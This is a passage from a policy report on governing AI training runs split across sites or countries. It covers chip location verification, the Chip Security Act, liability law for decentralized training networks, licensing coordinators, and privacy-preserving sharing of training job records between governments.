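Fixed sets would be more useful against conventional clusters. A buyer with many approved pods would find it hard to combine them for ordinary training and would have to use less efficient methods, which need more chips. The Trump administration has considered something similar for small exports. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, citing Reuters, describes a draft under which shipments of fewer than 1,000 chips could avoid a license only if the manufacturer monitored their use and prevented customers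 from linking them. Even without fast links, those chips could still be used for split training over an ordinary network.

### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the existing product closest to these proposals. In 2025 Nvidia described it as optional software that customers install to monitor their GPUs' use, settings and errors. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that its location feature estimates which country a chip is in by measuring how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

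TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the Fleet Intelligence software became generally available in May 2026. It works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin data center chips, but supports cryptographic attestation only on the newer two, which excludes the H100, a Hopper chip. NVIDIA runs the service that checks the signed reports, so an authority using it has to trust the company as well as the chip.

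On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security inspects them. The software is free, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will also conduct physical inspections after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News.

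Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That would be about 0.6% of Epoch AI's worldwide count if they were all H100s, and about 1.4% if they were all the GB200 chips in Rahman's figures. The number shows that the software works at a useful scale, but it doesn't measure how well the software detects diverted chips.

The Megaspeed smuggling investigation shows why Nvidia wants a check that works remotely. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some inspections of its shipments were blocked. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. He also told senators in written testimony on December 3 that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

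### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks into a legal requirement for advanced chips exported from the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would:

- make the Commerce Department require a way to verify the chips' location
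- make chip manufacturers report credible information about possible diversion
- have the department study further protections against misuse, theft and unauthorized transfers.

Senators added a companion measure to their version of the annual defense bill through a package of amendments, according to Mondaq. The two chambers must agree on a final text before the bill can become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 1 lawmakers were circulating revised versions of the chip provisions, and that the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. In November, the administration had commented on the measures but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times. Congress was still considering the Act in early December.

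Like the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, the bill will lapse unless it is enacted before the new Congress begins in January. Its prospects would still be reasonable, because the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, wants the chip provisions to become law.

The Act would help authorities find smuggled chips, including any used in a split run, but it would not help them recognize a run if all the chips were where they should be. The Commerce Department could use the study of further protections to examine training logs, if it interprets "misuse" broadly enough.

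### Old chips, foreign chips and tampering

New chip features don't cover existing chips that lack them. Aarne and colleagues estimate that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip metering, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, chips with this metering would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

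Adding equipment to existing chips could be faster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that developing a FlexHEG for location checks would take one to two years, and that mass-producing and installing it would take about another year. That estimate covers only the engineering. Owners would also have to hand over their machines, and those planning to break the rules would have little reason to cooperate.

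Chinese chips are a growing gap because a US law could not require Huawei to add American checks. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, puts Huawei's shipments in China at 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Fleet Intelligence would also miss the gaming cards that supplied much of the computing power for the Pluralis run, because it covers data center hardware.

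Owners have physical access to their chips, often for years, so tampering is a more serious problem than in ordinary online security. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in Intel's protected environments, even though Intel designed them to resist attack. FlexHEG would respond to tampering by erasing its keys or permanently disabling the chip, so a false alarm during a repair could destroy hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars.

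*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for making tampering visible rather than impossible, as inspectors do with nuclear material. This standard is sensible for large data centers, where inspectors can visit and examine the seals, but it offers less protection at hundreds of small sites that they may never see.

### Trust, privacy and sales

Governments may not accept checks that another country controls. Nvidia says its location software is not a "kill switch" (Outlook Business, *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*), but China's main cybersecurity regulator has summoned the company over concerns about the verification features (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*). China would be much more suspicious if the United States alone could refuse to renew a chip's license.

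Petrie and colleagues suggest two ways to build trust. Manufacturers could use open-source designs for the security processor so that other countries' experts could examine them. The experts would still need a way to confirm that the chips in use matched the published design. A license could also require approval from most or all of a group of governments. This would prevent one country from shutting down another's chips, but the governments might struggle to agree in an emergency.

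Location checks raise fewer privacy concerns than training logs because they need only a signed reply and a time, while logs can reveal a model's structure and the size of a company's cluster. An authority could reduce this risk by keeping detailed logs on the owner's premises and collecting only hashes until it had a reason to investigate. Hoefer also warns that a central record of chip locations would be a valuable target for hackers because it would map sensitive sites.

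The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Townhall. A worldwide requirement would be new and untested, but the claim that it may be infeasible is hard to reconcile with software that Nvidia already uses on 100,000 GPUs. Townhall's larger concern is lost sales. After Congress tightened controls on satellites in 1998, foreign manufacturers advertised products without American parts, and chip buyers might also turn to suppliers that don't track them. Huawei's recent growth is weak evidence for this, because it happened before any such requirement took effect and while other export controls were limiting Nvidia's sales in China.

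Congress could limit the effect on sales by starting with identity and location checks on new data center chips, where the technology is closest to ready. Training logs need a trial first. A developer planning an open training run split across several sites could turn on logging at some of them, and inspectors could then try to work out from the logs, without seeing the developer's records, which machines had trained together.

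## Liability and licensing for operators of permissionless training networks

Signed training logs could show that chips in several countries had trained one model, but an authority would still need to know whom to hold responsible. In a permissionless network, the contributors may never have met, and the programmers who wrote the software may have no say in what it trains. No court appears to have ruled on a training network yet, but US courts have decided several cases about similarly structured cryptocurrency services since 2022.

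### Who controls a training network

At least six groups could have legal duties, and one person may belong to several of them:

- Protocol authors write the software that the network runs on.
- A company or foundation often pays the authors and promotes the network.
- Coordinators choose the model and the data for a training run and start it.
- Token holders own a cryptocurrency that the network issues. Their tokens may let them vote on changes or earn a share of payments.
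- Hardware contributors do the computing on machines they own or rent.
- Publishers release the finished model's parameters, also called its weights.

Many of these networks keep their records on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. *SoK* (2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, also describes validators, who check the contributors' updates, and delegators, who back a contributor or validator with their own tokens in return for part of the rewards.

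In the internet training runs described earlier, an identifiable team kept much of the control. Prime Intellect's team could return INTELLECT-1 to a saved copy. Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, so the validator program that chose contributions also affected who got paid. Pluralis had the most control. It admitted each machine and ran two stages of the model itself, so it could have stopped the run at any time.

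Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centralization. A network is algorithmically centralized if its machines synchronize through a single server, and operationally centralized if an organization assigns the work and monitors the machines. A network would have to remove both to have no controlling party, and none had done so by mid-2025.

Many of these projects also have financial backing. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the best-known startups had raised about $145 million by 2025, including $50 million for Nous Research and $43 million for Gensyn. For now, an authority can usually find a company that could apply for a license or pay damages.

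### Who counts as a provider or developer

The EU's AI Act defines the provider of a model broadly. In the text quoted by *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), a provider can be a person, a public authority, an agency or an "other body". It can release the model under its name "whether for payment or free of charge", so giving a model away doesn't remove the provider's duties.

An organizer that releases a network's model under its own name fits the AI Act's definition of a provider well, especially since the European Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider. Covenant-72B was trained with enough compute to count as a general-purpose model, so if its publishers offer it in the EU, they probably have the Act's basic duties, such as adopting a copyright policy.

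California's SB 53 applies to anyone who starts training a model and uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. No training run over the internet has come close to that amount. The table shows how the two laws would probably apply if one did.

| Participant | Provider in the EU? | Frontier developer in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol author | No, unless they also release the model | No, if they only wrote the software |
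| Company or foundation | Yes, if it has the model developed and releases it under its name | Yes, if it starts the run |
| Coordinator | Usually | Probably, if they plan the whole run |
| Token holder | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hardware contributor | Probably not | No, because one contributor uses too little compute |
| Publisher of the weights | Only if they also developed the model or had it developed | Only if they also trained it |

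Suppose programmers release training software and then stop maintaining it. Two years later, token holders vote to train a model, 500 contributors supply the chips, and the software automatically copies the weights to a file-sharing network. Nobody has placed the model on the EU market under their own name. In California, whoever proposed the vote might count as having begun the training, but it would be hard to show that they used or intended to use the total compute. The New York and Illinois wording on a "group of persons acting in concert" would help, but authorities would still have to find the members.

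Liability and licensing rules are difficult to apply to permissionless training networks because the usual account of AI development assumes that a company builds the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes the developer as the organization that creates and trains the model, but no such organization exists in a permissionless network.

### When members are liable for a network

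A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that makes decisions through token votes, often without registering as a company. Several US cases have tested whether this structure protects its members from liability.

#### Ooki DAO

bZeroX ran trading software on the Ethereum blockchain from 2019 to 2021, when its founders passed control of the software to a DAO later named Ooki DAO. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued the DAO for illegally offering leveraged trading. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, the court let the case proceed because the regulator had adequately alleged that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued even if it has never registered.

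Nobody appeared in court for the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment with a $643,542 penalty and ordered web hosts and domain registrars to take down its website. According to the CFTC (2023), the court held that a DAO is a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, so it can break that law and owe penalties. The CFTC had separately found the founders liable as members of the DAO.

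The Ooki DAO judgment is a limited precedent because the DAO's absence contributed to the result, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CFTC Wins Default Judgment Against Ooki DAO* notes. Taking down a website also doesn't remove software from a blockchain.

#### Lido DAO

In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined the position of DAO members in more detail. Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency and earns fees by helping to verify transactions on Ethereum. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss, and sued the DAO and four investment firms that held tokens.

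An entity called Dolphin argued that Lido was only software and could not be sued. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed because the complaint described votes, a treasury and more than 70 employees. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership, even if they never meant to. General partners are liable "jointly and severally", so a creditor can collect the whole debt from any one of them.

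The judge let the claims against three of the firms continue because Samuels had alleged that they took part in running Lido. One of them, Paradigm, had reportedly advised on Lido's development and written code for it. The judge dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint alleged little more than a purchase of tokens.

A training network that sells access to its model and shares the revenue could easily meet this test. A passive delegator would resemble Robot Ventures, while a large token holder who also helped write the software would resemble Paradigm. Volunteers who give their model away might not be partners, because they don't run a business for profit, but a court could still treat them as an unincorporated association.

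The California ruling on Lido DAO allowed claims only against firms that had allegedly played a meaningful part in managing the DAO, but the judge left open the possibility that the partnership included everyone who had ever voted. The Defiant's *California rules governance participants are liable for Lido DAO's actions* reports that Miles Jennings, a lawyer at the investment firm a16z Crypto, objected that even posting in a forum could make someone liable. His objection overstates the ruling, but the open question about voters gives it some basis.

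The ruling also came before either side had presented evidence. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the case could still fail. In a later California case about a different network, an appeal court upheld a judgment for the Dfinity Foundation in January 2026, as described in *Dfinity's Appellate Win Affirming Summary Judgment in Securities Class Action* (2026) by Cravath, the foundation's law firm. That case concerned whether the foundation had sold tokens unlawfully, so it does not resolve the partnership question.

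### Software that nobody controls

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools many users' cryptocurrency to hide who paid whom. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, which prohibited Americans from using it. Six users sued, arguing that the Treasury could block only property (Morgan Lewis, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2024).

In November 2024 a federal appeals court agreed with them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Levin, McDonald and colleagues, in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, summarize the court as holding that immutable smart contracts are not property under the sanctions laws. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. The people behind Tornado Cash had permanently given up the power to change theirs, so nobody could control the programs or stop others from using them. The Treasury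 lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, in which case the court's reasoning would seem not to apply. It would probably not apply to today's training networks either, because a mixer can repeat the same operation forever, but a training run needs someone to choose a model and data, exclude faulty updates and decide when to stop.

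The decision also didn't protect Tornado Cash's developer, Roman Storm. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but reached no verdict on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. He faces up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group. Storm has asked the judge to acquit him. While that request was pending, she moved the retrial on the other charges to April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

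The two cases are compatible because *Van Loon* was about whether the government could block the software, while the jury had to decide what Storm had done. However, the line between writing software and operating a service remains unclear. The DeFi Education Fund told the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* quotes this warning and reports that members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from such prosecutions.

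Someone who runs a service directly has a much weaker defense. In September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog. The court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

### Promoting unlawful use, and breaking a network's rules

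The US Supreme Court dealt with an older kind of decentralized software in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people exchange files directly, and most of the files were copyrighted music and films. Neither company stored the files or could see each exchange. The Court ruled unanimously that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. The evidence of that aim included the companies' efforts to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service that courts had shut down for infringement.

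By analogy with *Grokster*, a protocol author who advertised a network as a way to train models without regulators noticing would be in a weak position, while one who only published a method for training over slow connections would not. But *Grokster* is a copyright case, and liability under it depends on users having broken the law themselves. Training a large model is legal in most places, so a protocol author would have nothing unlawful to promote unless a law required the run to have a license or the organizer to notify someone.

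A more recent case concerns participants who don't behave as a network's designers expect. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno ran an Ethereum validator and made about $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting a flaw in related software. Their jury deadlocked, and in 2026 the judge acquitted them because they had made no material misrepresentation. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her description of Ethereum as an environment "with no terms of use".

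The same could be true when a contributor submits harmful updates to a training network. Organizers who want an enforceable duty of honest conduct should state it in terms that each contributor accepts on joining.

### What the developers hope to achieve

Alexander Long of Pluralis argues that a few large companies will collect most of the value from AI unless there is an alternative. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) proposes one that is publicly owned, that anyone can use, and that no company can withdraw. With it, researchers outside the large laboratories could train their own models, and groups that don't trust each other could train one together.

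A law that made every participant liable could destroy these substantial benefits without preventing much harm. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralized AI by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. They say governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models remain far behind the best ones and society develops good defenses. Covenant-72B performed about as well as a model Meta released in 2023, so its marginal risk was probably small.

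The case for leaving these networks alone weakens as they grow. Long sees a clear possibility of training models several orders of magnitude larger than those of 2024. He also lists altering a model's "safety profile" among the uses of smaller networks, but leaves the effects on AI safety to later posts. Kryś and colleagues report that people in the field recognize the lack of an off switch as a problem but have no clear solution.

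### How the options compare

| Option | If nobody controls the network | If the organizers move abroad | Free-speech problems in the US | Effect on open research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Falls on contributors or on nobody | Damages are hard to collect | Serious if it covers publishing code | Severe |
| Negligence | Falls on contributors or on nobody | Damages are hard to collect | Smaller | Moderate |
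| Licenses for coordinators | Nobody applies | Works only if they need access to the market | Smaller if it covers running a network, not publishing code | Small with a high threshold |
| Duties for token exchanges | Works if there is a token | Works at exchanges within reach | Small | Small |
| Duties for hosts of weights | Works until copies spread | Works at hosts within reach | Serious | Moderate |
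| Safe harbor for small contributors | Leaves nobody to sue | No effect | None | Positive |

#### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this rule to manufacturers of defective software and components. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would cover a network that sells access to its model but probably not one run by volunteers.

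Strict liability would be especially harsh combined with the partnership rule. If Covenant-72B's 70 participants were partners and owed $7 million, an equal share would be $100,000 each. But the injured person could demand the full amount from the one university among them that could pay, and the university would have to recover the rest from the other 69, some of them anonymous.

Negligence is fairer, because it depends on what each person could reasonably have done. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a US court allowed a negligence claim to proceed against token holders of Ooki DAO's predecessor over a phishing attack in which users lost their cryptocurrency (Proskauer, *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack*). But a court decides only after the harm has happened, and the victim has to trace it to a particular model and a particular failure.

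*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. In a training network, that is usually the coordinator, who can choose safer data and test the model once for everyone, while a contributor with eight chips can do neither. The same work warns that if several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that isn't liable will invest too little in prevention. Validators and very large contributors should therefore keep some liability.

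#### Hosts and token exchanges

An authority could order a company that stores or distributes a model's weights to remove them. This would slow the spread of a dangerous model but wouldn't recover copies people have already downloaded. Requiring hosts to check every model before publication would be much more burdensome and might lead them to refuse unfamiliar research projects.

Token exchanges could refuse to list the token of a network that trains very large models without a license. According to the Lido ruling, many exchanges already require a token's issuer to help with their checks, so they often know whom to contact.

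Payment also seems to greatly affect how much computing power a network can attract. By Long's figures, the largest volunteer computing project peaked at less than 1% of the computing power that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. Bitcoin's paid miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, about 70 times what Meta's new chips would draw. This comparison suggests that exchanges would matter most for very large networks and hardly at all for small unpaid ones. It doesn't show how large a training network could become, because mining machines can't train AI models.

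#### Code as speech

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code as expression. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did. Whether model weights count as speech is still unsettled.

Requiring a license to publish training software would face a serious constitutional challenge and burden university research. A licensing requirement for operating a network above a certain size is easier to defend because it regulates conduct.

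#### Moving abroad

The Lido case shows that moving abroad gives operators only partial protection. Two of the founders lived in Cyprus and the Cocos Islands, the third's whereabouts were unknown, and according to the complaint, US courts couldn't reach any of them. Samuels sued their American investors instead. A training network whose funders, exchanges and customers are all abroad would be much harder to reach. The EU has somewhat more influence, because its duties apply to anyone who places a model on its market, wherever they are based.

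### Licensing coordinators and protecting contributors

The most practical approach would be to license whoever starts or manages a large run, and to protect small contributors from liability. The threshold could be 10^25 FLOP, about 20 times the compute of Covenant-72B, so no internet training run so far would need a license. An applicant would have to:

- name a legal entity that is responsible for the run
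- report the total compute and identify the largest contributors
- test the model before releasing the weights
- keep a working way to pause the run.

The last condition would affect these projects the most because it would rule out a fully peer-to-peer network above the threshold, which some developers ultimately want to build. Governments should say so openly and explain that a license without this condition would give them little control over a dangerous run.

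The law should also offer networks something in return for registering, such as limited liability for their members, who would then risk only what they had put in. Networks too small to need a license might then register voluntarily. Goldman's blog recommends forming a legal entity to limit members' liability, and Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as limited liability companies since 2021.

A safe harbor could cover contributors who supply fewer than 100 H100-equivalents, don't help manage the run, and stop within a few days if an authority tells them the run is unlicensed. A Covenant-72B participant with eight B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, would be well below the compute limit. Contributors would still be responsible for their own deliberate wrongdoing, such as sabotaging the model.

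The safe harbor has to depend on that notice because small contributions can add up to a large run. About 30 contributors with just under 100 H100s each could perform 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. If the safe harbor were unconditional and the run had no coordinator, nobody would be responsible for it.

Under the notice rule, an authority could publish a warning about an unlicensed run, and contributors who continued would lose their protection. Many would probably leave, particularly if exchanges had also stopped trading the network's token. Anonymous contributors and those in countries that didn't enforce the rule could continue, so licensing would work much better against organized projects than against a small group determined to avoid it.

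## Sharing information between countries about split training runs

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP and divides the work equally among data centers in three countries. Each country requires data centers to report any training job of 10^26 FLOP or more. Each part is 4×10^25 FLOP, which is too small to report, although it would take about 11,700 H100s 100 days at 40% of their rated speed. Even if two of the three countries' authorities shared information, they would find only 8×10^25 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

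The developer may still have to report the whole model under EU or California law, but regulators would have to rely on the developer's own compute figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that none of the threshold systems it examined has an independent way to check whether a developer has stayed below a threshold by training "across reporting boundaries".

To see the whole run, the three authorities would have to exchange at least four facts about each job:

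| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Company X | Subsidiary of X | Company X |
| Dates | March 1 to June 8 | March 1 to June 8 | March 1 to June 8 |
| Compute | 4×10^25 FLOP | 4×10^25 FLOP | 4×10^25 FLOP |
| Sites in contact | B and C | A and C | A and B |

The customer's identity and the dates suggest that the jobs belong together, and adding the compute figures gives the total. The last row helps distinguish one split run from three separate models that the same company is training at once. That row should include any storage service through which the sites exchange updates, as in Covenant-72B.

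To detect split runs, countries would have to share records of jobs well below 10^26 FLOP. If they shared every job of at least 10^25 FLOP, a run of 1.2×10^26 would appear in the records unless the developer divided it into more than 12 parts. The number of records would be manageable. A job of 10^25 FLOP takes about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, so the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide could complete at most about 20,000 such jobs a year.

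### Official channels in late 2026

None of the main channels between governments carries these facts about individual training jobs.

**The EU** comes closest. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for all member states, so a run split between France, Germany and Spain has a single regulator. National authorities can ask the office for help when they investigate an AI system built on one of these models. But the office receives a compute total for the model, not a record from each data center. The AI Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with non-EU regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement, which could provide a legal basis for sharing job records.

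**The network of AI safety institutes** deals with testing. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its ten members include the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore, but not China or Malaysia. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on evaluating models.

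**Export-control cooperation** does involve named companies. On November 24, the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. Malaysia's trade ministry then had data center operators told not to host or serve them (The Straits Times, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). The Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said US authorities could ask his government to confirm facts (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). He also wanted names and shipping manifests before acting on claims of illegal re-export (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). These exchanges are about who has the chips and don't cover what the chips are computing.

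**Malaysia's planned disclosure duty** has a similar limit. It concerns GPU imports and power use, and The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that it will cover only GPUs under US export controls. If country A in the example were Malaysia, its government might know about the 11,700 chips but not that they were running a third of a larger job. The ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. The government expects to put a data center bill to parliament in 2027.

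**The US–China dialogue** covers incidents and testing. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require major companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. A training run that goes smoothly would give neither side a reason to use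 the channel.

### Suspicious transactions and tax records

Banks in most countries must report transactions they suspect involve crime to a national financial intelligence unit. More than 170 of these units belong to the Egmont Group, founded in 1995, and exchange information over a secure network. A unit that receives information generally needs the sender's consent to pass it on.

The system shows that private companies can produce confidential reports in large numbers and that agencies can share them across borders, but using the reports is harder. US companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal year 2023. Europol found in 2017 that only about 10% of such reports in the EU led to further investigation, a share that had barely changed since 2006. Authorities checking training jobs would have at most 20,000 records a year, so they could examine a much larger share.

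The comparison with finance is weaker in other respects. A bank transfer normally identifies the sender and the recipient, whereas a data center has no routine reason to record which other sites belong to a customer's training run. Money laundering is a crime almost everywhere, but training a large model is legal in most places. A financial intelligence unit often asks for information because it already suspects someone, while in the three-country example no authority has a reason to ask.

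Tax authorities offer a better model for that last problem. Under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, more than 100 jurisdictions automatically exchange information each year, in a common format, about accounts held by one another's residents, even when nobody is under suspicion. The United States has not joined the standard, which leaves a large gap in an otherwise successful system.

### Data exchanges in arms control

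Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia exchanged lists of their long-range missiles, launchers and bombers every six months. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and the two countries notified each other when one moved or changed status. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. Russia then suspended its participation and stopped providing data, and the United States withheld its own data in response. The treaty expired in February 2026.

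Rivals can share sensitive records for more than a decade, but the exchange may stop when relations deteriorate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though the other side could have used the information to choose targets.

Training jobs are harder to track than missiles. Missiles last for decades, and countries can use satellites to check some of what others declare about them. A training job may be over in 100 days and leave little evidence except the records someone chose to keep.

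A closer parallel is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which can compare the exporter's and importer's reports when nuclear material crosses a border. Authorities could compare training records in the same way. If a run is split between two countries, each country's record should list the site in the other. Authorities would have reason to ask questions if only one country had a record of the run.

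### Matching customers without revealing them

Even the four facts in the table could reveal a trade secret, since competitors would like to know when a company is training its next model and how large it will be. Data center operators may also have promised their customers confidentiality. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted by The Straits Times, says that most Malaysian operators have such agreements, and that companies renting out only space and power may know little about who uses the chips. A reporting law would have to override these agreements and require tenants to report what the operators don't know.

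The first requirement is a shared customer identifier. Financial regulators introduced one after the 2008 crisis, the Legal Entity Identifier, which more than 2 million organizations have. Its records can include an organization's parent company, which would help connect the subsidiary in country B with Company X. Companies report their parents themselves, so providers would still need to check who owns their customers.

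With a common identifier, authorities could look for shared customers without exchanging their customer lists. One established method works like this for countries A and B:

1. Both authorities use the same public formula to turn each customer's identifier into a number, *h*.
2. A raises its numbers to a secret power, *a*, and B raises its numbers to a secret power, *b*. They do this in a form of arithmetic in which the original numbers are very hard to recover.
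3. They swap the results, and each applies its own secret power to what it received.
4. If both lists contain the same customer, both calculations give h^(ab). The authorities can see the match but can't read the other entries.

EU financial intelligence units already use a related technique. Their FIU.net system can compare disguised lists of names and show whether two units have an entry in common.

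The three authorities could then add up a matched customer's compute without revealing their individual figures. Each splits its figure into three random pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. In units of 10^25 FLOP, the pieces might be:

| Figure to split | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 4 | 9 | −7 | 2 |
| B's 4 | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| C's 4 | 2 | 8 | −6 |
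| **Sum of pieces held** | **8** | **6** | **−2** |

The authorities publish only the bottom row, which adds up to 12, or 1.2×10^26 FLOP. Real systems draw the pieces from a much larger range, so that no one can learn anything about a figure from a single piece of it.

Countries could also compare the records inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area on a chip. Baker and colleagues explain how several parties can give encrypted data to an agreed program there, which returns only the result. They propose this mainly for testing models. They also cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's trusted execution environments and related technology.

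These methods protect honest reports from being misused, but none of them can correct a false record.

### Privacy law and common formats

EU data-protection law is a limited obstacle, because it protects people and mostly does not cover information about companies. Login addresses and the names of account holders are personal data, so authorities should leave them out of the exchange. They also need to be clear about who may run the system. In 2019 the EU's data-protection supervisor found that Europol, which then operated FIU.net, was breaking the rules by handling data about people who were not suspects, and the Commission later took over the system. China's restrictions are broader. Its Data Security Law prohibits organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval, so Beijing would have to authorize any exchange.

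A common format matters because countries may measure the same job differently. If country A counts the operations actually performed, it records 4×10^25 FLOP. If country B multiplies the chips' rated speed by the time they ran, it records 10^26 FLOP for the same job. Even with the same method, a 30% margin of error like the EU's would put the true total for the three jobs anywhere from 8.4×10^25 to 1.56×10^26 FLOP. The format should therefore specify the method and require the number of chips and hours, so that another authority can repeat the calculation.

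Countries have not managed to coordinate their reporting rules for AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents and found that the reporting periods, where specified, were not comparable.

Countries can set different legal thresholds as long as they agree on a level for sharing records. For example, one country could impose duties at 10^25 FLOP and another at 10^26, while both exchange records of all jobs above 10^25.

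### Rivals and countries that stay out

The United States and China would each give the other a list of its largest AI projects. The incident channel suggests that they can cooperate where both feel threatened, but chips remain a source of conflict. The US announced its rule on remote access to chips three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Encrypted matching would let each side reveal less, but neither could be sure that the other had entered all its training jobs.

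If country C in the example stayed out, A and B would find a total of 8×10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold. But both countries' records would list a site in C, so they would know that part of the run was missing and could ask the developer how large it was. The list of sites in contact is therefore the most valuable of the four facts when some countries have not joined.

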